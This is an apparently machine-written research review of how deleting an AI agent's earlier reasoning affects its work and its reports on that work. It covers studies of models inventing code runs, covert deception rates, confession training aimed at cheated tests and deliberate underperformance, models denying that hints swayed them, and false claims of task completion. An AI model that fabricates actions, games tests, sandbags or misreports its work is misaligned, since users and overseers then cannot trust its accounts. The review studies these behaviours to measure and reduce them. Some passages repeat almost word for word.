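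Next, the researchers would copy each conversation into two branches, keep the reasoning in one and delete it in the other, and ask the same neutral question in both: "Did you run any code for that answer?" The visible text before the question would be identical, so any difference in the answers would be due to the deletion. If 40 percent of the answers were false after deletion and 10 percent were false with the reasoning kept, deletion would account for 30 of the 40 points. If the figures were 40 and 38, deletion would account for only 2 points, and the model would be misreading or misreporting a record it still had. The researchers would need to analyse first replies that claimed a run that never happened separately from honest ones, since a false claim in the visible text may mislead the model more once the reasoning is gone.

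To test the effect of training, researchers would repeat the experiment with three versions of the model. The first would have no reinforcement learning, the second would be rewarded only for correct final answers, and the third would get the same rewards minus a deduction for each claim that contradicted the log. If imitating human writers were enough to make a model invent runs, the first version would invent them about as often as the second. If rewards for outcomes were the cause, the second would invent more than either of the others.

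Transluce's transcripts can't substitute for this, because o3 received every follow-up question after its earlier reasoning had been removed. Transluce could also observe only the finished model, not earlier versions.

### Later OpenAI models

Later tests suggest that OpenAI's models became more honest after o3, though the published figures include other kinds of deception besides invented actions. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives average rates of covert (deceptive) actions across 24 test environments: 5.12 percent for o3 and 2.46 percent for GPT-5. The rate for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 was 28.36 percent. Developers normally make such versions by leaving out the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the standard model's low rate is probably due in large part to its final training and not to an inability to deceive.

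One of these environments directly tests reports of past work. The model has one tool that takes a measurement and another that reports measurements to an auditor, and Apollo Research checked whether the model reported what it had measured. The measurement is in the context when the model writes its report, so a false report can't be due to a missing record. Apollo Research says this test produced particularly clear cases of deception by GPT-5.

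The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking shows that OpenAI was still running the deception tests it introduced with GPT-5. It had also added two behaviours that its researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as deceptive: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A check that only compares the model's claims with its tool calls could miss the calculator behaviour, because the model does call the tool but misleads the user about why.

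### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to give true accounts of what they did, rather than only testing for false ones afterward. After a model answers, it receives a system message requesting a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

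The method depends on the confession's score having no effect on the reward for the main answer. A separate reward model scores the confession only on whether it lists all the objectives, analyses compliance accurately and covers the uncertainties. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more by admitting it. The reward model has no ground truth about whether the answer complied, so it scores how well the confession supports its claims with evidence.

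*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why its authors expect this to produce honesty. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance. Training on the task reward will favour the trick. In its confession, the model can either deny the trick or admit it and point to the line of code responsible, which is easy for the model to do and easy for the confession judge to check. Even if a denial fools the judge half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time.

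In general, honesty brings a higher expected reward than a false denial when v > h, where v is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and h is the chance that it accepts a false denial. The argument for honesty is strong when the model has invented a code run, because the judge can see that the transcript contains no tool call, so h is low and v is close to 1. The argument is weaker when the judge can't check anything. If the model dropped an idea for a bad reason and the answer shows no sign of it, a denial will nearly always succeed, and the reward gives the model little reason to mention it.

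OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using test sets that differed from its confession training and were meant to provoke cheating, broken instructions, scheming and false claims. On average, the probability that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4 percent. Because this figure covers both events together, the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model failed. That share would be 8.8 percent if the model failed in half of all cases and 22 percent if it failed in a fifth. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. In the terms used here, those are mostly misreadings.

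A second experiment tested whether a weak judge would spoil the method. The task was to write texts whose sentences had set numbers of words, and a model that was bad at counting judged both the texts and the confessions. In one example, the model had to write a chef's letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, it noted that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the true count was, and the judge tended to believe the labels. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad texts, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. In its confession for the chef's letter, it pointed out that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

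Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little because its reports were already mostly correct. When it had misbehaved, it was much more likely after training to name the objective it had violated, whereas before it had more often said it was unsure. Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent misses on that test, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

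### What the model could see when it confessed

The model confessed straight after answering, with its reasoning still in place. Barak and colleagues stress that the confessing model has the same weights as the one that answered and can use all of its earlier reasoning, including anything that was only in its activations. So these results show how well a model reports on its work when it has the full record. They give little direct evidence about a later turn in which the harness has removed the reasoning.

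In a case closer to removed reasoning, OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had produced the original answer without any reasoning trace. OpenAI takes this as a sign that honest confessions don't depend on readable reasoning and might carry over to future kinds of model. The result also suggests that the visible answer often contains enough information for a confession. For example, the model only needs to recount the words to check whether the chef's sentences are the right length.

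An answer written without reasoning contains the model's whole written attempt, whereas an answer whose reasoning has been deleted may depend on text that no longer exists. In the date repair, a model whose reasoning had been deleted could still confess that its first edit failed the test, but not that it had considered an outside library. If the deleted reasoning had contained the sentence "this probably breaks other time zones, but the tests won't notice", that would be lost too, even though a confession is meant to disclose such things.

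Researchers could test this with a small change to the experiment, deleting the reasoning before they request the confession and checking which admissions disappear. Barak and colleagues raise a related question that they hadn't yet tested, whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. If it did no better on its own, its confessions would probably be based on the visible text, and most of them should remain after the reasoning is deleted. A large advantage on its own transcripts would be surprising, because models recognise their own reasoning traces poorly.

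Models can also be trained or prompted to report honestly without confessions. Anthropic compared several methods on models that state things they believe to be false, and got the best results from prompts that encourage honesty and from further training on general examples of not deceiving. Both methods address misreporting, but they don't give a model information that its context lacks.

### Whether a trace secures a true report

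A model that keeps its reasoning can quote it to show what it wrote. But users often want to know why the model reached its answer, and the written reasoning is less reliable evidence of that.

*Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions whose prompts contain a hint about the answer. Earlier work had shown that reasoning models often fail to mention such hints even when the hints change their answers. Walden directly asked the models to reflect on anything unusual in the prompt. They flatly denied relying on the hints, even when they were allowed to use them, and even though the experiments showed that they had. The context still contained the hint and whatever the model had written about it.

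The title calls this lying, or misreporting in this report's terms, but the denials could also be honest mistakes. A hint can influence an answer through the model's activations without the model ever writing "I'll go with the hint". The trace then contains a normal-looking argument for the hinted option. A model that reads it back will find no sign that it relied on the hint, so it may deny this in good faith and still be wrong. Misreporting is the natural description only when the trace openly shows the model relying on the hint and the model then denies it. Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint shows that the hint had an effect, but it can't distinguish these two cases.

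Barak and colleagues met the same difficulty when they gave a monitor, a model that checks another model's behaviour, either the reasoning trace or the confession. In many of the tests for whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the trace. This didn't surprise them, because they had designed confessions to reveal broken rules, and a model can be influenced by a hint without breaking any. They also note that a model may answer the questions it gets honestly but leave out anything nobody thought to ask about.

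A trace can also leave out the decision itself. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) studied choices in which honesty has a downside, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict from a reasoning trace by Gemma 27B whether the final recommendation would be honest. The researchers cut off any trace that gave the decision away just before it did so. Gemini predicted the outcome correctly for about 97 percent of the traces that led to honesty but only about 53 percent of those that led to deception, even after nearly 1,000 words of deliberation. The paper describes the second figure as no better than chance, but the traces are a little more informative than that suggests. Assuming Gemini always predicted either honesty or deception, then in a sample with equal numbers of each, its predictions of deception would be right about 95 percent of the time and its predictions of honesty only about two times in three. A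 trace that reads as honest is therefore weak evidence of how the model went on to act, and a model reading its own old trace up to the same point might be misled in the same way.

An investigator who catches a model giving a false account of its work can first restore the missing record and ask again. If the false answer disappears, the model had been answering without the record. If it persists, the investigator can show the same record to a fresh copy of the model, labelled as someone else's session, and ask the same question. For example, a model might claim to have run twelve tests when the log contains none. If the fresh copy also reports twelve, the model is probably misreading the log. If the fresh copy reports none, the model can read the log, and its claim about its own work looks more like misreporting. This comparison isn't conclusive, because labelling the work as someone else's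 may make the model read more carefully.

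## Tool histories kept while the reasoning is deleted

In spring 2026, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, removed Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions but left its edits, tool calls and test results in place. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning only once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The cache would be empty by then, so a shorter conversation would be cheaper and faster to resume. After that request, Claude Code should have gone back to sending the full reasoning.

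The version released on 26 March cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well. Once a session had been idle for an hour, each request made the server keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was still using its tools, the message started a new turn, and Claude lost even its reasoning about the calls it had just made. In the date repair, a user might write "keep the function names as they are" when the model has corrected one of two functions that need the same change. The model would still see its first correction but not its plan to make the second.

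Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. Anthropic attributes these complaints to the fault, which it fixed on 10 April, but doesn't report how much harm the fault did. The company's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to find.

The complaints may also have had another cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes three changes as overlapping, but by Anthropic's dates only one of the other two overlapped with the fault that deleted reasoning. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code defaulted to medium reasoning effort instead of high, and a model that reasons less may also seem forgetful. The third change, an instruction to write shorter replies, began on 16 April, after the fault was fixed, so the 3 percent drop it caused on one evaluation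 was not due to deleted reasoning. InfoQ also cites an outside audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. Lower effort could explain that shift as well as lost reasoning could.

From 7 to 10 April, the fault was active without either of the other changes. Anthropic could roughly estimate its effect by comparing sessions from those days that had been idle for an hour with sessions that hadn't, although people may take long breaks more often in long and difficult jobs.

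### Reasoning and tool output in coding

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a coding agent loses. In this controlled experiment, two agents running on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received 100 real bug reports from public software projects, and hidden tests checked their repairs. Mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, while Trae agent also has a file viewer and an editor.

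The researchers treated each model call, with its reasoning, tool calls and outputs, as one step. In some runs the harness deleted content as soon as a step ended, and in others it always kept the last two steps. The table gives the number of tasks solved when the harness replaced all content of one kind with a one-line note. Without deletion, Mini-SWE-agent solved 72.6 tasks and Trae agent 74.6, averaged over five runs.

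| Deleted content | Mini-SWE-agent, last two steps intact | Mini-SWE-agent, deleted at once | Trae agent, last two steps intact | Trae agent, deleted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Tool output | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Reasoning, tool calls and output | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Deleting all the reasoning had no clear effect on the number of tasks solved, but deleting it immediately made the agents work longer. The median run took 105 percent more steps for Mini-SWE-agent and 35 percent more for Trae agent, and both agents reread files at 1.9 times their usual rate. Runs did not become significantly longer when the agents kept the reasoning from their last two steps. The model also wrote more reasoning per step after losing the old reasoning, up to five times as much with immediate deletion, presumably because it was working things out again.

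The fault in Claude Code normally left the latest block of reasoning in place, so it falls between these two timings. If Claude reacts as DeepSeek's model did, its users would have seen more rereading and repeated thinking, which fits the complaints of repetition, but not necessarily more failed repairs. Deleting all the reasoning at once also made Mini-SWE-agent's runs cost about four times as much and Trae agent's 1.7 times as much, at prices that discount cached text.

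Tool output mattered far more, but immediate deletion mostly tests how an agent works without information, not how it copes with losing a record of its work, because the agent never sees the contents of a file or the result of a test. When deletion was delayed, the agents could read each output when it arrived and fetch it again later. They reread deleted outputs up to five times as often as outputs still in the context.

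The comparison between rows also isn't entirely fair, because the reasoning contained far fewer tokens than the tool output. The model may also have memorised some of the public repairs during training, which would make it less dependent on its old reasoning. Mini-SWE-agent solved 14 tasks without seeing any tool output, and Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues give memorised fixes as one possible explanation.

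### Eight models without their old reasoning

Li and colleagues tested eight open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use. Each session has two to eight user turns, and the model has to carry out the user's requests by calling tools. Some sessions contain a lot of extra text or lack a function or a detail that the model needs. The benchmark's checker marks each session as a success or failure, mainly based on the simulated system's final state.

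The three conditions differ only in the reasoning that the harness sends back:

- *Retention* keeps the reasoning from every turn.
- *Cross-turn deletion* removes it from every turn before the current one.
- *Mid-session deletion* removes it from the first 40 percent of turns, rounded down.

All three conditions keep the actions and their results, along with the current turn's reasoning between tool calls. Five models ran all 794 tasks and three ran 200 of them, with three runs of each task per condition. The table gives rates in percent. A session counts as repeating if it contains the same call with the same arguments at least twice.

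| Model | Success, all kept | Success, cross-turn deletion | Success, mid-session deletion | Points lost by cross-turn deletion (95% interval) | Sessions with a repeated call (kept / cross-turn / mid-session) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 | 14.7 | 51.3 (47.2 to 55.3) | 18.5 / 26.5 / 22.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B-0414 | 19.2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 16.5 (13.1 to 20.1) | 15.0 / 7.8 / 11.2 |
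| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 | 23.8 | 1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) | 30.3 / 30.2 / 29.7 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.4 | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.1) | 38.5 / 34.7 / 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 | 36.2 | −0.5 (−3.2 to 2.2) | 44.4 / 46.1 / 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 | 35.4 | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) | 37.1 / 36.4 / 36.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 39.2 | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6) | 34.3 / 35.7 / 34.9 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) | 16.8 / 22.7 / 66.4 |

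Baichuan-M2-32B succeeded in 309 of 596 sessions with its earlier reasoning and in 3 of 573 without it. GLM-Z1-9B also lost most of its successes, while five models changed by about three percentage points or less. R1-Distill-14B did better without its earlier reasoning, but it failed at least 95 percent of sessions in every condition, so its results are of little use for studying what helps. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the three 32-billion-parameter models range from no loss to a loss of 51 points. The large losses recurred in all three sets of runs. Baichuan's were 53.0, 47.2 and 53.8 points.

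Li and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to deletion depends on the model version, at least for a given kind of task. They recommend that any service planning to delete reasoning first test the model with and without it.

The mid-session figures are harder to interpret than the others. In a two-turn session, 40 percent of the turns rounds down to zero, so the harness deletes nothing. The paper also reports 632 valid mid-session runs for Baichuan, although 200 tasks run three times each would give only 600.

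### Three ways of carrying on

Li and colleagues describe three reactions to deletion, based on the logs. In the first, which they call compensation, a model works out the lost steps again. Qwen3-8B finished one task in 6 calls with its reasoning and in 410 without it. In another task, it needed only one extra call.

The second reaction is looping. In one mid-session run, R1-Distill-14B listed a directory's contents 418 times with the same command. Two-thirds of its mid-session runs contained a repeated call, compared with 16.8 percent when it kept all its reasoning.

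The third reaction is a quiet failure, in which the model stops early and leaves the system in the wrong state. On one task, Baichuan made four calls and succeeded when its reasoning was kept. With cross-turn deletion, it changed directory once and stopped. A log of such a session contains no errors or long repetitions that would alert an operator.

Li and colleagues argue that old reasoning serves more to keep the model on course than to store facts. On this view, a looping model repeats calls "whose record vanished with the trace". But their experiment kept the record of those calls. Deletion removed only the reasoning, turning (c, s) into (⊥, s), so R1-Distill could still read its earlier directory-listing calls and their results.

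A session has at most eight turns, so at least 53 of the 418 calls must have come in a single turn. Within a turn, the harness keeps both the calls and the reasoning between them. Unless the earlier calls had overflowed the context, the model was repeating itself even though it had a complete record of that turn's previous attempts. Deleting reasoning from earlier turns may have started the loop, but a missing record of the repeated calls can't have kept it going.

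R1-Distill repeated a call in 66.4 percent of sessions under mid-session deletion but in only 22.7 percent under cross-turn deletion, which removes more reasoning. The amount deleted therefore doesn't explain the loops either. A history in which some old turns have reasoning and others don't may make this model loop more than a uniform history does. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the loops to the switch within the session.

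The evidence for compensation is also weak. A model that reconstructs a six-call plan shouldn't need 410 calls, and the 410-call session looks more like a loop that happened to end well. The comparison uses a single pair of runs at temperature 0.6, so some of the difference may be chance. Across all its sessions, Qwen3-8B repeated calls almost as often with its reasoning kept (44.4 percent) as after cross-turn deletion (46.1 percent). Deletion may not have changed anything for this model.

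### What Qwen3's chat template keeps

A chat template is a short program that turns a list of messages into the single text given to a model. Li and colleagues' harness passed every request through the model's official template so that the remaining messages would look the same in all conditions. But Qwen3's template deletes old reasoning on its own.

Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that the template finds the user's latest message and keeps only the reasoning after it. The template's code, quoted in a proposed change on Hugging Face, adds reasoning only to messages after the position `last_query_index`. Qwen treats tool results as a special kind of user message, so the template must skip them to find what a person last wrote. The template therefore keeps reasoning between tool calls in the current turn and removes it from all earlier turns, a rule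 Li and colleagues call cross-turn deletion.

If the researchers used this template unchanged, Qwen3 received the same kind of history in every condition, because the template would produce (⊥, s) for an old turn whether the harness supplied (c, s) or (⊥, s).

This would explain the small differences in success for all three Qwen3 models. The interval for Qwen3-14B excludes zero, but if deletion had no effect, at least one of three independent 95 percent intervals would still exclude zero about one time in seven. It would also explain why success stayed between 53.0 and 56.5 percent when Li and colleagues deleted 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of Qwen3-32B's old reasoning on 200 tasks. They took this as evidence that the old reasoning wasn't a store of facts, because deleting more of a store of facts should have done more harm. But if the template had already removed all the old reasoning,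 none of these deletions took anything more from the model.

One result that doesn't fit is that Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 37.0 percent of mid-session runs, compared with 44.4 percent with everything kept. Each figure comes from nearly 2,400 sessions, so the gap is about five times the standard error if the sessions are independent, and identical inputs would almost never produce it by chance. The harness may have treated mid-session histories differently in some other way, or the runs may have had different server settings. Comparing the rendered prompts would settle the question, and anyone repeating the experiment should do that before comparing scores.

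*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did find that Qwen3 benefits from its old reasoning. On the multi-turn part of the same benchmark, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B scored about 3 to 5 points higher with the reasoning history included, averaged over three runs. For Qwen3-8B, that gain is above the upper end of Li and colleagues' interval, which is 2.2 points. The two studies would agree if the old reasoning reached the model in Liu and colleagues' runs but not in Li and colleagues'.

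The difference could also have other causes. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3 points, and that adding a few instructions to the system prompt improved them substantially. If their version without history also removed the reasoning between tool calls in the current turn, it deleted more than Li and colleagues ever did. Even so, the near-zero results for Qwen3 are weak evidence that a model can do without its reasoning.

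### When models redo the reasoning

In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) let an agent work up to a certain step, then continued the task from that step twice, once with the earlier reasoning in the prompt and once without it. They did this in ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out simple experiments, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs.

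In ScienceWorld, removing the earlier reasoning made little difference to how many tasks the four Qwen3 models solved. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 0.8, and none was statistically clear. But three of the models needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation without that reasoning, on a server that reuses what it has already computed. Part of the increase comes from processing text again after a deletion. The agent also wrote more when it ran on the 8B model, whose output the paper describes. In one example, an agent restated a plan it could no longer see, which is better evidence of compensation for the missing reasoning than the session with 410 calls.

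On HotpotQA, the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 points across four models. A second set of runs with Qwen3-8B on the same questions showed a similar loss. Here the models didn't clearly compensate. Their runs without reasoning cost 0.70 to 0.92 times as much as those with it, although the intervals include equal cost.

The two environments may differ in how clearly they show the agent that something is missing. In a science game, the state of the equipment shows what remains to be done. In HotpotQA, an agent might have to find a film's director before it can look up the director's birthplace. The paragraphs it has read remain in the context, but it has to notice again which fact links them. If it overlooks the link, it can still write an answer, and the environment gives no sign that the answer is wrong. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

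Their method is also limited to cases in which the agent reached the branching point and both continuations ran as planned. Continuations differed even when both kept the reasoning, so a single pair shows little about the effect of deleting it.

Keeping more history doesn't always help either. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B did a series of ScienceWorld tasks in one long session. With all its reasoning kept, it solved 17 of 96 new tasks in the long session and 30 when each task began in a fresh session. With old reasoning removed, it solved 13 and 26, so the visible history of finished tasks was probably distracting too.

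### Unfamiliar histories

Baichuan's drop to 0.5 percent is too large for these explanations. Qwen3-32B solved 40.5 percent of the benchmark's tasks under cross-turn deletion, so an agent can do many of them without reasoning from earlier turns. Baichuan therefore can't have fallen so far because the tasks required information that was only in that reasoning. Something about the shortened history must have affected the way it worked.

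Perhaps the format was unfamiliar. If every earlier reply in Baichuan's training began with reasoning, a history without any would be unlike anything it was trained on. After several replies that go straight to a tool call, the model might also imitate them and skip the reasoning in the current turn, or stop after one call. Qwen3 would not have this problem, because its own template produces histories without reasoning.

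Format alone can also change scores. Liu and colleagues gave models the same dialogue either as separate messages in the model's normal template or as one long user message. Models scored about 6 to 8 points higher on multi-turn tasks with the separate messages. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues saw a larger effect when they deleted half the tool output at once. Trae agent solved 73 tasks when the harness replaced half of the outputs with a note and kept the others whole, but only 29 when it removed a random half of the tokens from every output. In the second case, the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damage to the project's files and tried to repair them.

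Reasoning that is kept can also be in a format unfamiliar to the model. In Wisznia and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b solved 3 of 88 ScienceWorld tasks with its old reasoning and 20 without it. The researchers had built its histories with their own version of Harmony, the message format for OpenAI's open models. The same model did well at Hangman with its reasoning kept, so it can use old reasoning in at least some settings. The ScienceWorld result may reflect how the researchers presented the reasoning more than whether the model needed it.

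A rendering error could also explain Baichuan's failures. If removing the reasoning also damaged a tool call or left an incomplete message, the model would fail in almost every session. Agreement across three sets of runs doesn't rule this out, because the same error would occur in all of them. Li and colleagues checked that their scores matched those of an earlier system, but correct scoring doesn't show that the prompts were correct.

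Researchers could separate form from content with four versions of each history:

| Old turns contain | If format is the cause | If lost content is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning | high success | high success |
| Nothing before the action | low success | low success |
| A neutral sentence where the reasoning was | high success | low success |
| The original reasoning rewritten as a short note | high success | high success if the note has what the model needs |

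The third row is the most informative. A neutral sentence such as "I will carry out the request" restores the usual form of a reply but not a plan or a conclusion. If adding this sentence brought Baichuan close to 50 percent again, the collapse would be almost no evidence of what the model had remembered.

### Two harnesses for the same games

The largest published gaps between runs with and without retained reasoning come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

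OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move but kept the move and a brief note. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so in a long game the model eventually lost the record of its early moves and their results.

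OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports that keeping the reasoning made the model think less before each move and follow more coherent strategies, and that compaction brought a further improvement. But it gives a score only for the two changes together. It also has an interest in the result, since both settings are part of the interface it recommends to developers.

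In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported a similar comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps OpenAI's encrypted reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's percentage scores on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
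|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The best-known pair of scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, compares maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 percentage points at maximum and 45.1 at high. Some press reports made a worse comparison, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7.

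Astra's notes in the Standard harness were often very precise. They recorded the positions of objects, the lengths of mechanisms and the next few moves in a shorthand Astra made up for the game. As with the private notes in Hangman, anything the model doesn't write down is lost, and a player may not know which observation will matter ten moves later.

Retained reasoning probably helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap is still 61.5 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when the model should write little or no private reasoning for the Provider Adapter to keep. Unless the encrypted state contains something else useful at that setting, most of this gap must come from compaction or from other differences in how the two harnesses present the game.

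Oddly, Astra's Standard score was higher with no reasoning effort (35.2 percent) than with low effort (17.5 percent). Without private reasoning, Astra may have done more of its working in the visible notes, which the harness kept. With low effort, the same thoughts could have gone into a reasoning trace, which the harness discarded. Comparing the lengths of the notes would be an easy way to check this, but ARC Prize doesn't report them.

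Extra effort helped much more in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter. A model that has to work out the game again before each move benefits from thinking harder each time. But the Provider Adapter scores are all between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, so extra effort could not have raised them much.

To measure the effect of retained reasoning, ARC Prize would need to test two more harnesses, one that keeps the reasoning but cuts off old messages and one that drops the reasoning but uses compaction. Existing runs of games short enough to fit into the context might already give a partial answer. Neither harness used in those runs has to cut or summarise anything, so the full list of moves and results should be available in both. If Astra still did much better with the Provider Adapter in those games, compaction couldn't be the reason.

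## Finding out whether an attempt worked

A model that still has all its reasoning can be wrong about whether a repair worked, because it usually wrote that reasoning before anyone tested the program. After the first edit in the date repair, the model could be in any of four positions.

| What the model can see | Example | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt and its result | the edit to the offset function, and a test report of 13:00 instead of 14:00 | why the time is an hour off |
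| Only the attempt | the edit, but no test report | whether the edit fixed the program |
| Only the result | after a rewind, the user writes "your last fix was still an hour off" | which fix failed |
| Neither | a rewind without any comment | that there was an attempt at all |

A model that sees only its attempt can usually run the tests to find out whether it worked. If it sees only the result, it can't recover the edit unless a file or log has kept a trace of it, so it may well make the same edit and get 13:00 again. Some results can't be reproduced, though. If the model emailed a customer and the harness dropped the reply, sending a second email would not repeat the first test.

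### Changed files, test reports and verdicts

After the second edit, the context may contain a changed table of time-zone rules, a test report showing twelve passes, and the model's statement that it has fixed the bug. The changed file shows only that the edit took place. The report shows how the program behaved on twelve inputs. The model's statement adds no evidence because it is based on text the model has already read. If the harness drops the test report but keeps the statement, the model will later read its own claim that the bug is fixed and have nothing to check it against.

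*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares such verdicts with the state of the system. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated personal apps, 75.8 percent of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal when they are done were false claims of completion. Some agents had only read data and then claimed to have finished. Comparing the database before and after the run would expose these claims, but models asked to judge the transcript often missed them because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success.

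Models can also miss their own successes. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in a simulated physical environment and must report when they have reached the goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, usually because it kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only 4 episodes.

### What a result reveals about the attempt

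A result can help to identify an attempt that the model can't see. Suppose a model has repaired many date programs, each time either correcting the code (method A) or updating the time-zone table (method B). It used the two equally often. A works 60 percent of the time and B 20 percent. The model now learns that one particular repair worked, but not which method it used. By Bayes' rule, which applies here just as it did to leftover edits,

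P(A | success) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

A failure is weaker evidence, raising the probability of B to only 67 percent, because both methods fail fairly often. If the model names A after every success and B after every failure, it is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the result. If both methods worked equally often, the result would be no evidence of which one the model had used.

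### Learning from mislabelled attempts

To learn which method works better, the model has to match results to attempts. Suppose it has a list of old repairs with their true results, but the labels A and B are right only 75 percent of the time, and equally so for successes and failures. A quarter of the repairs labelled A really used B, so the success rate under that label is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

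Suppose repairs made with method A succeed 60% of the time and repairs made with method B succeed 20% of the time. Both methods are used equally often, and the labels recording which one was used are 75% accurate for each. The measured success rate is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% for repairs labelled A and 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% for repairs labelled B, so the true gap of 40 points appears as 20. In general, with equal use of both methods and labels of accuracy a, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2a − 1, so it disappears at 50% accuracy.

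A smaller gap takes far more data to detect. With correct labels, about 10 repairs by each method would put the expected gap at two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With the faulty labels, reaching that threshold would take about 46 repairs under each label.

The errors do more damage if they depend on the results. Suppose the model has lost all its labels and restores them by the rule above, calling every success A and every failure B. These labels are right 70 percent of the time, almost as often as the others. But method A now appears to always succeed and method B to never succeed, because the model guessed the methods from the results and then used those guesses to explain the same results. Some models are more likely to claim successful attempts as their own, so a similar distortion could arise when a model sorts old attempts by who made them.

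*AgentAuditor* (2025) is a loose parallel from a different task. It grades the safety of agents by consulting 24 labelled examples. It did slightly worse when 6 of the labels were wrong, and fell below its baseline when half were wrong.

### Self-correction in 2023

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was one of two papers that year that shaped later research on whether models can improve on their own attempts. A model attempted a task, the attempt was scored, and a model then wrote a short lesson based on the attempt and its score. The next attempt began with up to three such lessons. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks in AlfWorld over 12 trials. A simple rule flagged an attempt as having gone wrong if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken over 30 actions.

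For programming, GPT-4 wrote and ran its own tests. On 50 hard problems in Rust, the researchers removed the tests in one experiment and the written lessons in another.

| Tests | Written lessons | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 60% |
| no | yes | 52% |
| yes | no | 60% |
| yes | yes | 68% |

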